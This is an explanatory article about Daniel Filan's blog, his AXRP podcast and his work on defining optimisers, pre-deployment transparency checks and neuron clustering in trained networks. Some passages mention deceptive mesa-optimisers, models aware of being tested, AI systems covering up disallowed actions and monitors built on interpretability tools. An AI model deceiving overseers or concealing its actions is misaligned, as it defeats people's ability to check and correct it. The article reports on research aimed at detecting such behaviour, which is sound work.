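# Daniel Filan's blog on AI alignment, interpretability and rationality

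## The blog, its author and its readers

Daniel Filan researches AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, and hosts the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP). He has kept a personal blog at danielfilan.com since at least 2018. Its posts range from technical questions about AI to the case for keeping a diary. Filan copied several of them to two discussion forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers could vote on them and dispute them. LessWrong is a community site devoted to rationality, which its members understand as the practice of forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions. The Alignment Forum is a companion site for technical work on AI alignment.

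Filan has also written forum posts and short notes with no stated connection to the blog, as well as academic papers, including some on whether the neurons in a trained network fall into clusters. Much of his technical writing is based on the belief that people should be able to tell what an AI system is doing from how it works inside, preferably before they let it act.

### Networks, alignment and interpretability

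Most of the AI systems in Filan's writing are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. It consists of many small units, called neurons, usually in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a number of its own, adds up the results along with a constant, and puts the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice for that function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with two inputs therefore computes

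output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b),

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, b is the constant, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is zero, inputs of 3 and 4 give an output of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give zero. Large networks have billions of weights.

A training program sets those weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It starts the network with random weights, runs it on examples, measures how wrong the answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times. In reinforcement learning, a variant that comes up often in Filan's posts, the program adjusts the weights to increase a reward that the network's actions earn in some environment, such as points in a game. Either way, the engineers get a network that scores well, and they can print out every weight without knowing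 what method the network uses.

In *DanielFilan's Shortform Feed*, a running thread of short notes on LessWrong, Filan described this difficulty in terms of parts and wholes. Multiplication, addition and the ReLU are easy to understand. A neural network contains little else, yet the consensus is that people cannot understand networks in the same way. Filan wrote that being interpretable "doesn't survive composition", meaning that a whole may not be interpretable even if all its parts are. Interpretability is also the name of the research field that tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks. Some researchers, including Filan, call the field transparency as well.

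AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want of them. In *A theory of how alignment research should work*, a blog post from late 2024, Filan wrote that nobody knows how to make "super-smart computers that do our will", or even has a sense of what the design would be. Part of the difficulty is that a network can score well in training because it pursues what its designers had in mind, or because it pursues something else that happened to go along with a high score. Two such networks may behave alike until circumstances change. Filan noted in the same post that researchers can study a network's behaviour or its implementation, and interpretability is the attempt to study the implementation.

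### The posts and where they appeared

Four posts can be traced to the blog through the forums. The earliest is Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), about what it takes for a system to count as pursuing an objective. The LessWrong version opens with "Crossposted from my blog". The second is the announcement of the podcast on 23 December 2020. LessWrong's *AXRP* page lists it with danielfilan.com beside the title, which is how the forum usually marks a link to an outside site. *Why keep a diary, and why wish for large language models* has the same label in the forum's list of Filan's posts, dated 14 June 2024. The fourth is *A theory of how alignment research should work*, which Filan copied into the shortform thread.

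Those dates leave long gaps, and the forum copies are probably a poor guide to how often Filan wrote. Around the end of 2022 he made a list of "blog posts I could write up in the next few days". It included an inventory of the things he carried every day and his version of the familiar essay urging people to start a blog. He later marked both as finished.

Other pieces are easy to mistake for posts on Filan's blog. *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, a 2018 news item from CHAI, the research centre where he was then a student, calls an Alignment Forum essay a "blog post" and doesn't mention his own site. *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, which describes how he would like to judge a system before anyone deploys it, is also a forum post. One of his notes, which defends a Protestant doctrine against a Catholic critic's argument, came from a source called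 "Superstimulus".

| Date | Title | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* | Alignment Forum | Understanding the algorithm inside a network |
| 2018 | *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* | Blog, LessWrong, Alignment Forum | What counts as an optimiser |
| 2020 | *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* | LessWrong, Alignment Forum | Checking a system before its deployment |
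| December 2020 | *Announcing AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast* | Blog, LessWrong, Effective Altruism Forum | The launch of the podcast |
| June 2024 | *Why keep a diary, and why wish for large language models* | Blog, LessWrong | Memory and past selves |
| Late 2024 | *A theory of how alignment research should work* | Blog, LessWrong, Alignment Forum | How theory and experiment should fit together |

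The diary post is the blog's most personal. Filan had just woken from a dream and wished he had kept a better record of his earlier selves, especially his childhood self, towards whom he felt something like a duty of care. Diaries are slow and dull to read, so he imagined a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) reading them for him and simulating the person who wrote them. The idea appealed to him even though he was, in his own words, an "AI doomer".

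The alignment writing is only somewhat more formal. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* is a short essay in ordinary prose, but *A theory of how alignment research should work* is a nested list of bullet points. Filan warned at the start of the list that he had thought about it for less than an hour and that it might be "obvious to everyone but me, or totally wrong". An interview with the pseudonymous essayist Gwern on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast had prompted him to write it. He also posted an outline of an argument for making AI companies legally liable for disasters without developing it further, hoping readers would either take up the policy or tell him what he had missed.

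A forum gives a writer who publishes at that stage many readers ready to find mistakes, which a personal site does not. In one note, Filan worried that the homeschooling movement would lower birth rates by making each child take up more of parents' time. After readers on LessWrong and Facebook replied, he wrote that the biggest flaw in his argument was its assumption about the hours, since homeschooling takes up less of the day than he had supposed. Under *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, commenters suggested fixes for the definitions he had attacked, and Filan answered several of them with new counterexamples. The post also reached people beyond its comment thread, and one reader pointed out that its central example features prominently in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about trained systems that come to pursue objectives of their own.

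### From Berkeley to MATS and METR

Filan wrote the earlier posts as a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In August 2018 he spoke to about thirty students at a summer school on alignment, on topics including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from what that person does (CHAI, 2018). Earlier that summer he had spent more than two weeks at a fellowship programme, discussing open problems with newcomers to the field and with researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its theoretical work on AI risk. The essay on mechanistic transparency dates from that June.

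Filan received his doctorate in computer science in 2024. According to METR's staff page, *Daniel Filan*, he was a Senior Research Manager at MATS, a programme that trains people for alignment research under established mentors, before he joined METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI systems. His LessWrong posts from his time at MATS include a curriculum on AI safety strategy (October 2024) and a piece on how the programme selects mentors (January 2025). He worked on risk assessment at METR, which by mid-2026 described him as former technical staff.

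In an undated note, Filan wrote that his income came largely from Good Ventures, a foundation whose money comes mostly from Facebook investments. He wondered whether he should disclose this whenever he joined a discussion of Facebook. He observed that nobody else did, but didn't settle the question.

### AXRP

Filan has hosted the podcast for most of this career. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which he defines in *About* as the risk of a catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's future potential. In each episode he interviews a researcher, usually about a particular paper, and asks what the work shows and how it might reduce that risk. The first three episodes appeared on LessWrong on 29 December 2020, six days after the announcement. The guests were Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, all colleagues of Filan's according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches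 AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021).

The main 2025 episodes of Filan's interview podcast, *AXRP*, run from an hour and forty-one minutes to three hours and twenty-two, according to the show's Apple Podcasts listing. In the longest, he and the legal scholar Peter Salib discuss whether giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts would make them less likely to attack people. They also discuss how law reviews choose their articles. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Filan also released nine much shorter interviews, numbered 38.0 to 38.8.

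Every episode of the podcast has a full transcript at axrp.net. LessWrong's estimated reading time is 126 minutes for the 2021 interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, compared with two minutes for the diary post. In a guide for would-be podcasters, Filan wrote that a transcription service costs about a dollar per minute of audio, and that someone then has to listen to everything again and correct the errors. At that rate, transcribing the Salib interview would cost roughly $200 before corrections. Filan credits three successive editors and, from August 2022, a helper with transcription. Listeners can help fund the podcast through Patreon and Ko-fi. A sister podcast, *The Filan Cabinet*, covers whatever else interests him.

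Several guests on Filan's podcast work on questions that he had raised in writing. Hubinger appeared in February 2021 to discuss *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Gabriel Weil, whose paper on suing AI companies Filan cites in his liability outline, appeared in April 2024. *A theory of how alignment research should work* recommends Jason Gross's work on compact proofs as a check on interpretability, because researchers who really understand a network should be able to write a shorter proof that it performs well. Gross spent more than two and a half hours explaining the method on the podcast in March 2025, a few months after that note. The note also mentions *Inventing Temperature*, a book on how scientists learned to measure heat. The book comes up again in the January 2026 episode, in which David Rein of METR explains how the group measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

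By mid-2026, Filan's list at axrp.net had reached episode 49, a conversation with Caspar Oesterheld about program equilibrium, a topic in game theory. The list had 58 conversations in total, including the short interviews and one numbered 7.5.

It is harder to compare the podcast's audience with the blog's. LessWrong members vote on posts, and the points roughly measure approval among people who saw them there. The diary post had 9 points and one comment in the forum's list of posts by Filan. The 56 AXRP episodes on LessWrong's page, which runs to January 2026, have a median of 22 points. The highest-scoring episode, with 72, is an interview with Daniel Murfet on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn. The blog post that announced the podcast earned 54 points, more than all but four of the episodes.

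On that measure a typical episode did better than the diary post, but one small personal essay is weak evidence for judging a blog. Points also exclude anyone who reads danielfilan.com directly or listens through an app, and Apple's listing for *AXRP* has only nine ratings, averaging 4.4 out of 5. On LessWrong, 33 of those 56 episodes got no comments, whereas *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, a few hundred words long, started an argument over what an optimiser is.

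## What counts as an optimiser, and how to check an AI before it is used

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* begins with a hypothetical engineer who uses reinforcement learning to select a controller, a network that takes in observations and returns actions. The controller earns a high reward in training. Unknown to the engineer, it does this by running its own optimisation, choosing actions that score well on some measure that has so far correlated with the reward. After deployment, such a controller might steer the world towards outcomes nobody wanted. Filan wanted a definition of optimisation that people could check from the controller's code, without running it.

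The definition he attacked compares the world with the system in it to the world without it. A system S optimises an objective U to the extent that

U(world with S) ≫ U(world with S missing, or doing something random).

Filan attributed versions of this idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and to Caspar Oesterheld.

### The bottle cap, the liver and the Go player

The lid of a water bottle fits the definition because it makes the water far more likely to stay in the bottle. Without the lid, or with a hole in it, the water would evaporate or spill. But the lid is only a rigid object, and its designer did the optimising. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, came up with the example in a conversation with Filan.

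Yudkowsky's version does not count a lid as an optimiser, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than "an optimiser". Filan was uneasy with this test because he thought a clumsy optimiser should still count, even if it fell short of its goal in complicated ways that were easy to predict from its source code.

He therefore used his own liver as an example, since it has no simple physical description. If it vanished or behaved very differently, he would die, earn nothing and have much less in the bank. He also found it hard to imagine anything his liver could do, with the rest of his body held fixed, that would make him much richer. By the definition, his liver is an excellent maximiser of his bank balance, which is absurd. Filan explained the connection through evolution, which favoured creatures that reproduce a lot, and digestion, which he needs to earn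 a living.

One reader tried to repair the definition by calling lids and livers "downstream from an optimizer". Filan replied that there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the Earth's crust, so the crust would be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. His liver would still be downstream from an optimiser of his income. The reader then added that the system must come causally after the optimiser. Another reader suggested considering mediation, since a liver affects a bank balance only through health.

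A more radical reply was that optimisers exist only in the mind of an observer who doesn't know how the thing works. Bubbles in boiling water grow, split and die much as bacteria do, but they don't seem alive to anyone who knows the physics. Filan disagreed, using the example of the upper confidence bound algorithm, which chooses among options by weighing both their past payoffs and how uncertain those payoffs are. He wrote that even if he understood the physical workings of a machine running this algorithm, it would still seem to him to be optimising.

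The definition can also miss optimisers. In a later forum note, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapted a thought experiment about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob, unaware of a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. She couldn't have done otherwise, yet she seems responsible. In Filan's version, he is playing Go well, picking moves by imagining where they lead. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays badly or disappears. So removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is surely not optimising to lose.

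A commenter wasn't sure that the example worked. If Filan cared only about his side winning, not letting Shin play would be a failure to optimise for that goal. The difficulty, the commenter admitted, is that Filan doesn't know Shin is there. To judge a mistaken agent fairly, an observer has to know what it believes, which again means looking inside the system.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* used the bottle cap to motivate a definition based on a system's internals. Evan Hubinger told Filan on AXRP that the paper counts a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible plans or actions according to some objective. A Go player does this, while a bottle cap and a liver don't. Filan objected that training selects mostly on behaviour, so a behavioural definition might make it easier to predict what training will produce. Hubinger replied with the example of a network that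 learns to reach the exits of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the exit. The network may have learned to seek exits or to seek arrows, and nobody can tell which by watching it until it is tested in a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

"Internal search" classifies all three of Filan's cases correctly, but an engineer would still need a way to recognise search in a model's weights. In a review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that would let people decide whether a controller was an optimiser without running it. He still held that "agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He thought the post had not started a fruitful public conversation.

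### Optimisation as recovery from disturbance

Alex Flint discusses both the bottle cap and the liver in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an "optimizing system" as a whole physical system that tends to move from a broad set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, into a smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts at x = 1 and repeatedly applies

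x ← x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

The first step takes x from 1 to 1.004, and later steps move it towards 1.414. If someone changes x to 3 halfway through, the program still ends up at 1.414. A negative number can send it to −1.414 instead, so the basin of attraction is narrower than Flint states. A team of builders is an optimising system too, because they will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. A satellite is not, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

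The bottle cap fails Flint's test. The water starts and stays inside the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out does not tend to return. Filan thought the definition also worked for the Go player, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

Flint's account of the liver is less satisfying. A person earning money, together with the economy, is an optimising system. Flint argues that asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He would drop the concept of an optimiser and ask only about the whole system.

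That avoids the absurd conclusion about the bank balance, but Filan's engineer wants to know about the controller itself. Flint's test also requires facts about the environment and about how the controller and environment would behave together under disturbance, and the engineer wants an answer before letting them interact. In the comments, Flint agreed that it was very difficult to say much about intentions from this outside view.

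Readers found other problems with the definition. It excludes a program that minimises a function by solving an equation in one step, which plainly optimises but follows no path that anyone could disturb. It also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimiser. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page from the research group Dovetail, accepts that such simple systems count and treats agents as the more interesting class. Elsewhere in the wiki, Dovetail acknowledges that the terminology has not settled.

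### The case for a check before deployment

In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan explained how he would use such a definition. Most approaches he knew of started from a blueprint for building aligned AI. He had no blueprint, and wanted to understand other people's systems well enough to filter out the dangerous ones.

His first premise was that training gives too few guarantees. He assumed that powerful AI would consist of something like neural networks, and that engineers couldn't simulate everything it would encounter. It would be hard, for instance, to simulate every situation that the chief executive of Amazon might face. Other people would also react to the system, sometimes to exploit it. Some events can't occur in training at all. No training run could include the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody in 2020 could factor, but they would eventually appear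 in the real world. A mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself optimises for something, could behave well until those factors appeared.

Filan's second premise was that if a simple check would show that a system was going to be disastrous, its developers would run the check and hold the system back, since catastrophes are bad for developers too. He set aside groups that mean harm, and systems that become dangerous only in combination.

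On these premises, developers lack a way to check whether a system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. Filan wanted a "zero-shot" check, one that produces a result before deployment. He rejected the alternative of starting with simple systems, scaling up slowly and fixing problems as they appeared, because systems a little smarter than humanity might be far more dangerous than systems a little less smart, and their developers would have had no warning.

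The method he had in mind comes from *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). The Alignment Forum copy opens with "Cross-posted on my blog", so CHAI was right to call the essay a blog post, and it is the fifth post traceable to danielfilan.com. In the essay, Filan imagined tools that would write out a trained network's algorithm as pseudocode, an informal program for human readers. The pseudocode could use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as each could be broken down into smaller steps. The smallest steps would be pieces of the network that a person could understand with pen and paper within an hour.

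Putting the pieces back together should give the original network, or one so close that the differences don't matter. The steps also have to be meaningful. Describing a 256-layer image classifier as "run the first 128 layers, then the other 128" is accurate but doesn't help anyone understand it, whereas a step that finds floppy ears is informative. Filan later added a note apologising for not crediting Chris Olah, a pioneer of this kind of research, whose conversations and early experiments had probably influenced the essay.

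The programmer Wei Dai doubted that anyone could read the result. Dai had once rewritten compression code from scratch because of a bug he couldn't figure out, and he expected a human-level AI to look like "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". Filan hoped to avoid this by adding to the training objective some simple quantity that pushes networks to be understandable. In the 2020 essay he also ruled out using a machine learning system to explain networks, unless that system was already transparent and verified.

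Developers who can read a network's algorithm still need to know what to look for. Filan looked to agent foundations for the answer, meaning the theory of what agents are and which of their features lead to unwanted behaviour. He wanted its terms to have structural definitions, which refer to facts that are easy to obtain before a system runs. Subjective definitions depend on an observer's beliefs or preferences. Performance-based definitions depend on facts that emerge only once the system is running, when it could already do harm.

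One definition he rejected has both faults. It defines an agent as a system whose behaviour nobody can usefully predict mechanically, but people can predict by assuming that it comes close to optimising something. Whether a mechanical prediction is useful depends on who is predicting, and anyone with the source code can compute the behaviour. Testing a prediction that assumes optimisation requires some behaviour to compare it with.

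A subjective definition can be disguised as a structural one. For example, "X is a Y if you are scared of it" can become "X is a Y if the nearest human, when asked, says they are scared of it". Anyone can apply the new version, but it doesn't help the nearest human decide whether to be scared.

Filan's example of a better conversion was temperature. Physicists can define it as the rate at which a system's energy E changes with its entropy S, at fixed volume V and particle number N:

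T = (∂E/∂S) at constant V and N.

He classed this definition as subjective, which makes sense if entropy measures an observer's ignorance of what the particles are doing. The alternative defines temperature as the reading on a thermometer left in contact with the system until the two reach equilibrium. For a rational observer, the two definitions give the same temperature for almost all systems. A definition that depends only on beliefs can therefore become structural if someone works out which circumstances justify which beliefs. Filan conceded that nobody had yet found a satisfactory equivalent for "optimisation" or "belief", and that extracting the necessary information from a network might take an impractical amount of computation.

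### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah agreed that analysing networks was useful and wanted more people to do it, but he doubted that developers would ever avert a catastrophe by understanding a dangerous system mechanistically and deciding not to deploy it.

Shah's first example was the laptop. He had a lot of training in computer science and still didn't understand laptops at a mechanistic level, even though engineers design them for other people to understand and teachers have written good material about them. Neural networks have neither advantage. Filan replied that only a system's developers need to understand it, and that they can divide the work. Nobody has to follow every logic gate as long as someone understands each subsystem and how the subsystems combine. By that standard, he thought, laptops are already transparent to the companies that make them. Shah dropped the example,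 which he had meant only to illustrate how hard the task is.

Cost was the more serious problem. Shah expected the effort of understanding a network to grow at least in proportion to its size, and probably faster. He roughly calculated that training an image classifier cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years understanding one. At $250,000 a year, that came to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Including data collection might reduce the ratio tenfold.

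Filan expected later efforts to understand networks to be cheaper, because the first had taught researchers what to look for. He was also studying how to make networks modular so that people could understand them in parts. He noted, too, that training costs grow faster than networks do. One paper had found that a language model's error falls as N^−0.08 with the number of weights N, and as C^−0.05 with the cost of training C. If both describe the same improvement, then C grows as N^1.6. The cost of understanding a network could therefore grow somewhat faster than the network without outpacing the cost of training it. Shah found this plausible, but it only keeps the ratio of understanding cost to training cost from getting worse. Filan agreed that a ratio of 100 would probably be too expensive.

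Shah listed other ways of preventing a catastrophe that he found more plausible, including laws against building powerful AI, more cautious researchers, safety benchmarks, and impact regularisation, which discourages a system from changing the world more than its task needs. Filan didn't see how transparency could contribute to any of these if it was as hard as Shah expected. Shah answered that it would still help with several. A law could forbid large systems that their developers can't explain, and research on transparency would make such a law easier to follow. A demonstration that an AI was deceiving people would also be more convincing if researchers could show the deceptive reasoning and rule out a strange bug as the cause. Filan agreed about demonstrations but not about laws, because a rule that developers could barely manage to follow would compare badly with other rules.

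The two also had different problems in mind. Shah quoted Hubinger's view that anyone who must decide whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive has "already lost", and should have designed the training to avoid the danger. Filan imagined someone following a theory of how to build aligned AI and then using transparency to check whether it had worked. A developer would want that check however good the theory was, but the resources it required remained the proposal's weak point.

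### Interpretability in 2025 and 2026

Two leading interpretability teams have since moved away from the complete account of a network that Filan wanted. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly, and would measure its progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited an influential example, Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that researchers were testing it.

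Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss something. The team also investigates misbehaviour after the fact, often to find out what a model was "thinking" as it acted.

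Some of the new tools, such as the Jacobian lens, extract much less than pseudocode. The lens reads out concepts that a language model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens averages many of them across positions in text, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the network's internal states into clusters, fitting a Jacobian to each and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. Their version more reliably identifies the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning.

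A list of concepts can alert a developer to a problem without explaining the algorithm behind it. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, though Lindsey reports that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors watch a system while it is in use, but Filan wanted to judge it beforehand. Shah's doubts about the full programme look justified so far. However, he and Filan both believed the research would be useful, and the teams' continued investment in looking inside models supports that belief.

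Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more hopeful about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. A famous neuron in the network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which helped persuade researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata blames ordinary flaws in InceptionV1's design and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

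If this holds generally, the effort that understanding takes may grow much more slowly than Shah feared. Cammarata, who calls the essay a working hypothesis, also proposes running experiments "at agentic scale", which would replace many of the person-years in Shah's estimate with work by AI. Filan's rule against unverified machine learning in the checking process would then become a serious constraint. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but noted that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether it applies to the companies' unpublished designs. The problem of composition from Filan's short notes also remains, since even a network of legible neurons may have an algorithm that nobody can follow.

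### Tools first, then theory

In 2020 Filan expected transparency research and agent foundations to inform each other. Four years later, in *A theory of how alignment research should work*, he put the steps in order. He wrote that theory alone had not been practical, so researchers should study neural networks that show behaviour relevant to alignment and build a theory from what they find. This requires tools that show how the networks work. Filan mentioned sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as features that people can try to interpret. Researchers can certainly build such tools, but it isn't obvious that the outputs measure anything of interest, so he demanded that a tool help people understand models "in ways that matter".

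*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason for that demand. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A tool that finds a convincing algorithm in an untrained network would be a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a trained one. The paper proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

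Once the tools worked, Filan wanted researchers to use them to study phenomena such as deception and eventually to prove theorems, for example that models in certain situations never become deceptive. He based this plan on an "imagined history" of physics in which people built steam engines, learned that temperature and entropy were worth tracking, worked out how these related to pressure, and arrived at thermodynamics and then statistical mechanics. Temperature, which the 2020 essay used as an example of a good definition, here illustrates how long such a definition can take to find and how much practical work may have to come first.

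Filan still gave theory a role from the start. Researchers need an idea of which situations matter before they can choose what to study, and he credited theory with first raising the possibility of deceptive mesa-optimisers. He also warned that his plan didn't really address the difficulty of studying an intelligent being that might work against the researchers. People studying steam engines never faced that problem, but Lindsey cites AI systems' attempts to cover up disallowed actions as one reason for Anthropic's change of priorities.

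## Clusters of neurons in trained networks

When Shah objected to the cost of understanding a network, Filan answered in part that people might understand it piece by piece. This requires a way to divide the network into pieces. Layers are unsuitable because the neurons within a layer have no connections to each other and a layer rarely has an identifiable job. Filan and his colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They called a network clusterable to the extent that it divides this way.

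Their first paper on the question, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), now carries a notice that *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) supersedes it. The later paper covers larger networks and describes attempts to make networks more clusterable.

### From weights to groups

Both papers first turn the network into a graph whose nodes are the neurons, including the input pixels and the outputs, and whose edges are the weights. Each edge's strength is the absolute value of its weight, so −2 counts as much as 2. The method ignores the constants that neurons add to their sums. It needs no data, so anyone with the weights can apply it before the network runs, which is when Filan wanted to check a system.

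The next step is to score a proposed division of the neurons into groups X₁, …, X_k. The score is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total edge strength of each neuron in the group, added together, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end. A low n-cut means that the edges between groups are weak relative to the groups' volumes.

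Suppose a network has inputs A and C and outputs B and D. The weights from A to B and from C to D are both 1, and the weight from C to B is 0.1. If A and B form one group and C and D the other, only the edge from C to B crosses between them. Each group has a volume of 1 + 1.1 = 2.1, so the n-cut is 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1, or about 0.095. If the neurons are grouped by layer instead, with A and C in one group and B and D in the other, every edge crosses. The n-cut is then 2.1/2.1 + 2.1/2.1 = 2, the worst possible score for two groups.

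The n-cut divided by the number of groups is more intuitive. It is roughly the share of a typical group's connection strength that goes to other groups, and is just under 5% in the good division above.

A real network has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so the papers use an approximation called spectral clustering. Let A be the table of edge strengths and D a table with each neuron's total strength on the diagonal. The algorithm computes

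L = D⁻¹(D − A)

and finds its eigenvectors, which here are lists of one number per neuron that L merely rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. The algorithm keeps the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, because these tend to give similar numbers to neurons with strong connections between them. In the four-neuron example, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number and is no help. The second gives A 1.1, B 1, C −1 and D −1.1. A standard method for grouping nearby points, k-means, then puts A with B and C with D. The second eigenvalue is 1/11, and it would fall to zero if the weak weight disappeared.

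Any uneven set of weights will divide into groups to some extent by chance. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the result, and repeated this 50 times for each network. If the weights on C–D and C–B in the example swapped places, both strong connections would end at B, and no division into two groups would score below about 1.02. If a trained network divides more cleanly than all 50 of its shuffled versions, the arrangement of its weights is unlikely to be due to chance.

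### Which networks beat their shuffles

The 2021 paper first tested multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Pruning late in training set the smallest weights to zero until 90% of all weights were zero. Some networks were also trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them.

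All 20 MLPs trained with dropout or no extra technique beat every shuffle, both before and after pruning. Penalties on large weights, a common way to keep a network from overfitting, had erratic effects. None of the ten networks trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to a weight's absolute value, beat its shuffles at either stage. With an L2 penalty, which is proportional to a weight's square, one of ten did before pruning and six did afterwards.

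Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small filters across an image. Here, each node is a channel, the map that one filter produces. Results for CNNs were much less consistent, as this selection shows. All the figures use 12 groups.

| Network and data | Training | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Result against shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | Neither pruning nor dropout | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 beat all 50 |
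| MLP, digits | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 beat all 50 |
| MLP, digits | Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 beat all 50 |
| Small CNN, digits | Pruning and dropout | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 beat all 50 |
| VGG (a larger CNN), CIFAR-10 photographs | Dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 beat all 50 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photographs | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 beat all 50 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photographs | Pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 beat all 50 |
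| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | Other researchers' network | 4.13 | 4.19 | Beat all 100 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet photographs | Other researchers' network | 2.91 | 2.94 | Beat 99 of 100 |

The paper tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 versions of itself with shuffled weights, but some of the differences are tiny. Shuffling Inception-V3's weights raises its n-cut by only about 1%. Its n-cut is low mainly because its designers built it from parallel branches.

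Even the best digit MLPs are far from separable. An n-cut of 8.35 over 12 groups means that about 70% of a typical group's connection strength goes to other groups, so studying one group alone would miss most of its connections. The share is about 77% after shuffling and 85 to 87% before training. The 2020 paper describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Dropout unexpectedly made networks more clusterable. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* had reasoned that it might make them less so, since a neuron that can't rely on a few others should spread its weights across many. The paper left the reason for the result as an open question. In its tests on shrunken greyscale CIFAR-10 images, nine of ten pruned networks trained with dropout were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, compared with one of ten trained without it. Those networks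 classified only 42% of test images correctly, so they are weak evidence about networks that work well.

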